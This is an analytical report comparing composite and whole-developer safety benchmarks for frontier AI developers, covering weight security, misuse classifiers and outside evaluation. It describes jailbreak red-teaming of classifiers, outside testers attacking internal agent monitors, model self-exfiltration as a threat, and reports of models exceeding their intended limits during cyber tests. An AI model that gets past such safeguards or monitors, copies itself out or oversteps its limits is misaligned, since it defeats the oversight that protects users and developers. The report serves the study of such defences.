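# Safeguard-by-safeguard and whole-developer benchmarks for frontier AI safety

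## What are the two benchmarks, and when do they differ?

A safety benchmark for AI developers is a level of protection against which a regulator or other outsider can measure a company's precautions. One way to set the level is to look at what the most careful developers already do. If one developer leads in every area, its practices set the benchmark. Often, though, different companies lead in different areas. For example, one may guard its models best against theft, while another is better at screening out dangerous requests. The benchmark can then take two forms. A composite benchmark combines the best practice in each area, whichever developer it comes from, so it may describe a set of safeguards that no single developer has. A whole-developer benchmark is the complete set of safeguards of the developer that is best overall, including its weak spots.

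### Developers and their safeguards

"Frontier" means the most capable AI of the day. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, applies the word to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) instead defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone. A benchmark built from peers leaves out any developer that falls outside the chosen definition.

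The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safeguard in its glossary as a protective measure intended to keep an AI system from causing harm. It can be technical, like a filter, or organisational, like an outside audit. The harm at issue is catastrophic, and SB 53 sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

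Weight security protects a model's weights from theft or leakage. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief would also need the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply.

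A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers for dangerous content and blocks or flags what it catches. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, distinguishes input classifiers, which often target attempts to get around usage rules, from output classifiers, which check the model's answers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained one of each to recognise information about chemical weapons and used both to guard the company's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

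Outside evaluation is the testing of a model or its safeguards by a body independent of the developer, and it varies widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. Evaluators who do get early access have typically tested versions of a model through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That paper dates the first "embedded" assessment, in which evaluators receive access like that of employees, to March 2026. In that assessment, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of such work. Two companies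 can therefore both claim outside evaluation even if one was tested in much more depth, so a useful score has to reflect how deep the evaluation went as well as whether it took place.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Many contain if-then commitments, under which the developer will apply certain protections if a model shows a given dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework. SB 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The law lists mitigations, third-party assessment and the security of unreleased weights as separate items that the framework must describe. A framework is a statement of intent, so its score can differ from the score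 for the safeguards actually in place.

### Why the practice of peers can set a standard

Legislators rarely know in advance which measures will make a company safe enough. British safety law therefore imposes a general duty. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect their employees, and others affected by the business, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Under its interpretation, an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the money, time and trouble outweigh the risk.

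The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, illustrates the test in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would clearly be proportionate. Most real cases fall between these two, and inspectors usually decide them by comparing what the firm does with "relevant good practice" rather than by doing a calculation.

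HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE expects firms to meet at least this standard, though a firm may use another method if it can give assurance that the risk is no greater. The designer of a new plant starts with good practice and then considers what more is reasonably practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that firms can legitimately rely on good practice because the people who established it will already have considered its cost and technical feasibility. The courts ultimately decide whether a firm has met its duty.

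Someone still has to decide whose practice counts. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually exceeds the legal minimum. Its guidance to inspectors treats it as a fallacy that a high standard becomes the legal one because a few employers have adopted it; HSE must first evaluate and recognise the standard. This caution is especially relevant to frontier AI, where the whole industry is a few employers and a leading practice may have only one adopter. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, argues that one developer's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical. Even if a single adopter shows that a measure is feasible, the British test would consider cost and risk before requiring every competitor to adopt it.

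### The benchmarks in notation

Number the developers i = 1, 2, …, n and the areas of safety j = 1, 2, …, m. Let s(i,j) be the score of developer i in area j, with higher scores for better protection. Each area has a weight w(j), which expresses how much it matters; no weight is negative and together they add up to 1. Developer i then has the total

T(i) = w(1)·s(i,1) + w(2)·s(i,2) + … + w(m)·s(i,m).

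For the composite benchmark, take the highest score that any developer reaches in each area and call it c(j). The benchmark is the list c(1), c(2), …, c(m), and its total is

C = w(1)·c(1) + w(2)·c(2) + … + w(m)·c(m).

The whole-developer benchmark uses the scores of the developer with the highest total, b. It consists of b's full row of scores, s(b,1), s(b,2), …, s(b,m), and its total is T(b).

The composite total can never be the lower of the two. In any area c(j) is the best score on the table, so b's own score there can equal it but not beat it. Multiplying by a weight that is zero or positive leaves that order intact, and so does adding up the areas. The gap between the totals is

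C − T(b) = the sum over all areas of w(j)·[c(j) − s(b,j)],

which is just b's shortfall behind the leader in each area, averaged with the weights.

No term in that sum is negative, so the gap is zero only if every term is zero. This means b must lead or tie for the lead in every area with a positive weight. Conversely, a developer that leads or ties for the lead in all those areas has the total C, which no developer can exceed, so it is best overall. If no developer does this, the composite total is strictly higher than the best developer's total.

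The "peer ceiling" of Stelling and colleagues is a composite of this kind, drawn from 65 weighted criteria for safety frameworks. It came to 54%, while the best single developer scored 34%. The number of criteria affects such a figure. Suppose a rater splits security into staff vetting and network protection, and divides the old weight so that every developer's total stays the same. If different developers lead on the two parts, the composite rises because it takes the higher score on each part, while T(b) does not change. Splitting criteria this way can widen the gap between the two benchmarks but never narrow it.

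### An invented example

Alder, Birch and Cedar are imaginary developers, each with scores out of 100 in three equally weighted areas. Alder keeps its weights on isolated machines that few employees can reach. Birch runs the best classifiers on both requests and answers. Cedar lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. A fourth developer, Dogwood, has a lower total score than any of them.

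| | Weight security | Misuse classifiers | Outside evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Birch | 50 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Cedar | 40 | 45 | 80 | 55 |
| Dogwood (lagging) | 55 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Composite benchmark | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Whole-developer benchmark (Alder's row) | 90 | 60 | 45 | 65 |

The totals of the two benchmarks differ by 20 points, all because Alder scores 25 points below Birch on classifiers and 35 below Cedar on outside evaluation. Each area carries a third of the weight, so the combined 60-point shortfall lowers the total by 20.

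Under the whole-developer benchmark, Dogwood must raise its weight security score by 35 points and its classifier score by 30. It doesn't need to improve its outside evaluation, since its score of 50 already beats Alder's 45. A regulator using this benchmark would have no basis for demanding more in outside evaluation, where the best developer happens to be weak, even though Cedar has shown that far more is possible.

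Under the composite, Dogwood must still raise its security by 35 points. It must also raise its classifiers by 55 points to match Birch's and its access for outside evaluators by 30 to match Cedar's. The total is 120 points, compared with 65 under the whole-developer benchmark. Points are a poor guide to expense, though, since 30 points of outside evaluation might take a contract and some desks, while 35 points of security might take a rebuilt data centre. Alder, Birch and Cedar would also fail the composite. None of the four developers has ever combined Alder's isolation with Cedar's open access, so the table cannot show that the two are compatible.

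The whole-developer benchmark, as defined here, is a set of scores that a developer must match in each area. A regulator who asked only for Alder's overall score of 65 would set a different, looser standard. Dogwood could meet it with scores of 60, 85 and 50 by using Birch's classifiers and doing hardly any work on security, but its weights would remain much easier to steal than Alder's.

Changing the weights can change which developer is the whole-developer benchmark, but it changes only the total of the composite. Suppose outside evaluation counts for half and the other areas for a quarter each. Cedar's total becomes 61.25 and Alder's 60, so Cedar is now best overall and its scores become the whole-developer benchmark. To match Cedar, Dogwood now needs 15 more points on classifiers and 30 more on outside evaluation, but none on security, because its 55 exceeds Cedar's 40. The composite's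 scores stay at 90, 85 and 80, while its total becomes 83.75.

For real developers, the choice between the benchmarks depends partly on how much the two differ and on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It also depends on whether one company could run all the leading safeguards at once (joint feasibility) and on whether outsiders can reliably tell who leads, in a single area or overall.

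## How far apart are the two benchmarks in published ratings?

In published ratings of AI companies, the gap between the two benchmarks ranges from almost nothing to 28 points out of 100. Three ratings are detailed enough for the comparison. One scores the commitments in companies' safety frameworks, another scores what companies disclose about their models, and the third grades their safety practices more broadly. The gap varies partly because the ratings cover different subjects, but it also depends on how finely the raters divide each subject into areas and which companies they include.

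### Commitments in safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four dimensions of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which warning signs will trigger stronger protections. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks on whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

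A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion, and a firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The peer ceiling of 54% is 20 points above Anthropic's total.

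| Dimension | Median | Anthropic | Highest single developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 26% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 21% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The ceiling for risk treatment may be slightly too low, because recalculating it from the individual scores suggests that it omits the criteria on watching for new risks after release. Including them would raise the overall ceiling by less than a point.

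Governance contributes most to the gap, at 6.5 of the 20 points. Anthropic leads that dimension but is still 26 points below the ceiling, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance ceiling is high because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which an AI company can copy, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. On that reading, the ceiling for risk analysis is only 39% because the industry has worked out so little of it so far.

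In the published scores, Anthropic does best overall but trails at least one other company on 39 of the 65 criteria. It has or shares the top score on the other 26, but every company scored zero on three of those. One of the three is a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

No framework scored above 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, so the composite can't either. A company could match its peers' best provision on every criterion and still score 46 points below full marks.

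The choice of benchmark matters a lot for a lagging developer. A developer with the median score would need 16 more points to match Anthropic's total and 36 more to reach the peer ceiling.

Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, so their scores don't cover version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fall short, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

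If Anthropic's score on that one criterion fell to zero and nothing else changed, its total would drop by about 1.6 points, calculated from the study's weights. OpenAI would then be the best developer overall, and its scores would become the whole-developer benchmark. The peer ceiling would not change, because three other companies would still score 50%. Version 3 made other changes too, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that one company's revision can replace the entire whole-developer benchmark. The composite falls only if every company with the top score on a criterion drops below that score.

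### Public disclosure

The most recent ratings of transparency show a much smaller gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. The index measures disclosure, not the strength of safeguards. The indicator on model theft, for example, concerns whether a company discloses its security measures.

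Each indicator is worth one point, so the composite total is the number of indicators that at least one company meets, and the whole-developer total is the highest score of any single company. In the first edition in 2023, companies together met 82 indicators and the best single company met 54, a gap of 28. In 2024 the totals were 96 and 85, a gap of 11. In December 2025 IBM scored 95 out of 100, so the gap can't have been more than 5. It was probably no more than 4, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

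The shrinking gap is weak evidence that companies are converging on leading practice. The researchers changed their method between editions. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies used these to disclose information they had never published. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that several became harder to satisfy. The gap almost closed in that edition, but the average score fell by 17 points to 41. One company had come close to the composite, while most of the others disclosed less than before.

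IBM's result shows that a single company can meet nearly every indicator that any of its peers meets. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because IBM isn't in the "frontier five" that Stelling and colleagues identify as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

The gap is small largely because of IBM. IBM meets 95 indicators, including 6 that no other company meets, so the other twelve companies together must meet at least 89. They can meet at most 93, assuming that no company earned the point for overlap between training and test data. The next-highest score, calculated from averages that Wan and colleagues report, is about 73. Without IBM, the gap would be roughly 15 to 21 points.

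For Anthropic and OpenAI alone, the gap is two points, because a composite of the two companies scores two points higher than Anthropic. OpenAI discloses enough to meet two indicators that Anthropic doesn't, one on rewards for people who report flaws in a model and one on the company's policy for keeping and deleting user data. Calculating the gap for all the frontier developers requires their results on each indicator, because total scores don't show how much the companies' disclosures overlap.

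### Safety practice in broad domains

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise and disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assembled evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators for the Summer 2026 edition. It used public material up to June 3, 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (strategy and research on threats to humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

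Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, using absolute standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI leads in risk assessment, so a composite would take five grades from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment. That grade appears to run from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead there must be smaller than 0.4. If the six domains count equally, the composite's overall score is less than 0.07 above Anthropic's. At this level of detail, it would hardly matter which benchmark a regulator chose.

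However, the domains are very broad. The one on safety frameworks has four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Stelling and colleagues grouped their 65 criteria under the same four headings. The panel combined all four into a single grade, a B- for Anthropic and a C+ for OpenAI, so its grades don't show that OpenAI was ahead on two of the four in the more detailed study.

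Other domains may hide similar differences. In risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with strong elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities during a test). It also praises Google DeepMind's watermarking, an indicator in the current harms domain, where Anthropic has the highest grade. Grading these indicators separately might well have produced more leaders and a wider gap between the two benchmarks.

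The composite can fall if all the leading developers weaken the same commitment, because the best remaining practice is then weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

### The number of areas

A composite of the best practice in each area depends on what counts as an area. The scores published by Stelling and colleagues can be used to calculate the composite for several ways of grouping the same 65 criteria into areas, without changing the companies, scores or weights.

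| Division of the criteria | Number of areas | Composite total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 1 | 34% |
| Dimensions | 4 | 37.5% |
| Sub-areas | 13 | about 43% |
| Individual criteria | 65 | 54% |

With a single area, the composite total is the best developer's total. With the study's four dimensions, it is the average of the highest score in each, (32 + 28 + 41 + 49)/4 = 37.5%. The study also divides its dimensions into 13 sub-areas, such as audit and risk modelling, and taking the best developer in each gives about 43%. Taking the best developer on each individual criterion adds another 11 points.

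The total rises because the best score on each part can come from a different developer, as in the earlier example of splitting security into two parts. It stays the same only when one developer has or shares the top score on every part.

Oversight of risk decisions, one of the 13 sub-areas, gives equal weight to a board committee that oversees these decisions and a body outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% on the first part for its Safety and Security Committee, which can review management's decisions and demand reports, and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic scored 75% on the second part for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the company's safety reports and has a say on policy changes, and OpenAI scored zero. Anthropic averages 50% over both parts and OpenAI 45%, so the best score for the sub-area as a whole is 50%. Taking the best score on each part instead gives 90% and 75%, which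 average 82.5%.

Splitting other sub-areas into parts makes no difference to the composite. In the classification of known risks, OpenAI has or shares the top score both for covering the main risks and for explaining why it leaves others out. The composite is therefore 62.5% whether the two parts count separately or together.

How the areas are divided also affects what a lagging developer would have to do. If oversight is one area, the developer could match the leader by copying Anthropic's arrangements, even if its own board committee remained weak. If oversight is two areas, it would need a board committee as strong as OpenAI's and an outside body like Anthropic's. A regulation requiring "the best practice in each area" could mean either. With four dimensions, the standard would be barely higher than Anthropic's own total, while with 65 criteria it would be 20 points higher.

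Such a rule is therefore incomplete until it lists the areas. It should also fix the list before anyone sees the scores, because a person who knew them could raise or lower the standard by redrawing the areas. More detail isn't always better. When raters make errors of judgement, the highest of twelve scores tends to be one that was too generous, and a composite of 65 criteria takes the highest score 65 times. A better reason than detail for separating two measures is that a company needs both, however well it does on one.

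### The pool of developers

The choice of companies matters almost as much. Stelling and colleagues found that a company outside the frontier five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for a management committee dedicated to AI risk, while the best score among the frontier five was Meta's 25%.

Recalculating the peer ceiling for the frontier five alone gives about 48%, which reduces the gap between the ceiling and Anthropic's total from 20 points to 14. With only Anthropic and OpenAI in the pool, the ceiling is about 43%, still 9 points above Anthropic's total. Nearly half of the original gap therefore remains with just these two companies, whose totals are one point apart, because they are strong in different areas. On disclosure, the same two-company gap was only two points, because Anthropic's strengths there include almost all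 of OpenAI's.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's contribution to the composite warrants some caution. Leaving G42 out would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points, mostly because the composite would lose the score for G42's risk committee.

Adding a company to the pool can never lower either total, because both are built from the highest scores, but it can widen or narrow the gap between them. A company that is mediocre overall but excellent in a few areas widens the gap by raising only the composite, as happened when the framework study included companies outside the frontier five. The gap narrows when a company is strong in nearly every area and raises the whole-developer total more than the composite. In the transparency index, including IBM raised the composite by six points and the whole-developer total by about 22, which nearly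 closed the gap.

Stelling and colleagues offer two interpretations of the high scores outside the frontier five, which bear on whether a standard for frontier developers should draw on companies that aren't at the frontier. Frontier developers may have something to learn from these companies, or the companies may find ambitious promises easy to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

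Whether frontier developers should have to match a practice from a company with less capable models probably depends on the practice. More than half of the drop from 54% to 48% comes from risk governance, whose provisions cover things like committees, named risk owners and internal audit. A company can show that these are possible without building the most capable models, and frontier developers could reasonably have to match them. A safeguard that a company has tried only on weaker models, or for far fewer users, is less convincing evidence of what a frontier developer can do.

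## Which developers lead on weight security, misuse classifiers and outside evaluation?

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has the best-documented practice in misuse classifiers and outside evaluation. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence who leads on weight security. Leadership in late 2026 is therefore less evenly split than in the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, although outsiders can see much more of some areas than others. Anyone can test a company's filters by using its public service, and the terms it offers evaluators usually become public. Companies keep their defences against theft mostly secret, partly because a full description would help a thief.

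### Weight security

RAND's study defines five levels of security by the class of attacker each could probably stop, and gives a rough size and budget for each class.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
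| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their routine work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, on a top-priority target | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The study counts 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Because a thief needs only one way in, a level has to describe all of a developer's defences. A company with a well-guarded data centre but careless password habits would rank no higher than its passwords allow. Level 5 is still being worked out, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns it into requirements for AI data centres, is a first revision.

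Anthropic uses its own scale, whose labels are easy to confuse with RAND's. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections against theft and misuse. The company had begun preparing these protections before any of its models required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). One security measure limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, copying them out would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

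Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, extends the required protection to insider threats. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names RAND's level 4, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This recommendation isn't a claim that Anthropic has reached level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reported stronger security for new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons, according to an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

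These statements don't rank the companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of models that companies use internally, places frontier developers as a group at roughly RAND's level 3. By that estimate, no developer could hold off a well-resourced state, and none is clearly ahead. The estimate is one commentator's overall impression, and developers at the same level could still differ widely.

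METR has come closest to an outside check. In March 2026, one of its staff members attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, also spent three weeks and found a number of new weaknesses. Both exercises dealt mainly with the systems that monitor AI agents inside each company, though the one at Anthropic included some security systems. They show that skilled outsiders can find holes at both companies, but they don't establish a RAND level for either. Anthropic's offline monitoring also still misses some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog that reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report.

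The only numerical comparison is of written commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the containment commitments in each safety framework, defining containment as information security that prevents both model theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Amazon scored 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI zero.

Amazon's large lead in containment makes the choice of benchmark matter. A composite drawn from all twelve companies in the study would set the containment standard at Amazon's 74%. A whole-developer benchmark based on Anthropic, which had the highest total, would set it at 40%. xAI would fall 74 points short of the first standard and 40 points short of the second.

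Amazon and Microsoft both run big cloud-computing businesses and have had to explain their security to corporate customers for years, which probably helped them write precise commitments. Neither belongs to the "frontier five", so one could object that their safeguards have been tried only on weaker models. That objection has less force for weight security than for misuse filters, because protecting a large file is much the same job whatever the model can do. But a company with a more capable model has to expect better-funded thieves, so Amazon's commitments are good evidence of what a developer can promise and weaker evidence of what would be enough.

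### Misuse classifiers

An input classifier estimates how likely a request is to seek dangerous help and blocks it if the estimate passes a set threshold. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. A stricter threshold blocks more dangerous exchanges but also more harmless ones, so figures on attacks stopped mean little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

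Anthropic has published the most detailed results on misuse classifiers. Its "constitutional" classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test in which outsiders looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the model answer every forbidden question in a set. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, and none found one. However, the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use.

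The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Human attackers did better against this version than the machine-written prompts had. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

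*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The new system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and uses much less computing power. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is the strongest published result for any developer's classifiers, but Anthropic designed the test, ran it and chose what to report.

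Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, as rud.is points out, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block a broader range of content. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for invited users. If the classifiers failed, the public would therefore get abilities that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release.

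OpenAI has its own monitor for biological danger, a reasoning model that reads a conversation and decides whether to block the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (the safety document released with the models) that testers had spent about 1,000 hours gathering dangerous conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked 98.7% of them.

OpenAI's 1.3% miss rate and Anthropic's 4.4% figure can't be used to rank the two systems because the companies measured different things. OpenAI measured how many dangerous conversations its monitor would recognise, while Anthropic measured how many deliberate attacks got useful content past its whole system. The attacks also differed in difficulty, and Anthropic's test covered chemical weapons while OpenAI's covered biological ones.

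Success rates per attempt can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try again. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which gives a p of about 7%. A developer could accurately advertise that its model resists 93% of attempts, even though an attacker who tried ten times would have an even chance of getting through. The figure comes from tests of models in general, not of any one company's classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

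For this reason, the time an expert needs to break a safeguard is a better measure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

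This kind of comparison could settle who leads, since the same testers attack different companies' safeguards with the same aim. But the institute didn't name the two models, so a regulator could learn from its results that the best safeguards are far better than the weakest, but not whose they are. The times also go out of date quickly because models, filters and attackers' methods change.

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to rank. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it reported adding deployment controls and real-time monitoring in 2025, but no public results from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) allow a fair comparison with the other two.

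Anthropic therefore appears to lead, because it has published the results of repeated tests of its classifiers, including the failures. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have classifiers that are just as good and have published less about them. Leading also doesn't mean that Anthropic's classifiers are good enough. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute listed them among the constructive efforts on threats to humanity's survival, but judged those efforts as a whole "entirely inadequate".

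Leading practice on misuse classifiers offers little to developers that publish their weights, because anyone can download such a model and run it without the classifiers. Bengio and colleagues call the techniques for protecting open-weight models immature. The more promising approach they describe is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A benchmark modeled on Anthropic's filters would need a different requirement for these developers.

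### Outside evaluation before September 2026

Two years ago, outside evaluators had little access to unreleased models. In a comment on the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, wrote that the group would like to test models before release. Unless the US government required such testing, it was up to each company to arrange it.

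By 2025, testing before release had become normal at the leading companies. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) company survey, OpenAI said that its outside testers had included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Those who assessed o3 received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and hack.

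The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AISI work with several developers by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to sign a voluntary agreement of this kind. Anthropic lists the same two institutes and METR among its outside testers, so the two companies differed little in who tested their models.

OpenAI narrowly leads in risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, partly because of its range of outside testers, but the index predates the most important changes in this area. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended limits over the summer during cyber tests by two outside partners.

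Google and Meta also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, no company had withheld anything that mattered to its conclusions. These four cases are evidence against any lagging developer's claim that such access is impractical.

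Anthropic stood out earlier for letting METR criticise its reasoning in public, which makes outside evaluation more useful than if METR could only confirm the company's claims. METR read the full text of a 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and judged whether Anthropic's five redactions in the public version were reasonable (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a later Anthropic report, on the danger of AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

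METR's dated list of publications includes, between October 2025 and early November 2026, seven reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic, three devoted to OpenAI, and none devoted solely to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The list omits some work, including the four-company pilot, and METR is only one evaluator. Still, the difference suggests that Anthropic had a closer relationship with METR than OpenAI did before either company made a pledge about it.

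In 2026 Anthropic also let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford study how people use its products by analysing roughly 250,000 conversations in a way that protected users' privacy. Anthropic limited its right of review to privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse the models.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress and committed his company to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, but the two companies have since acted quite differently.

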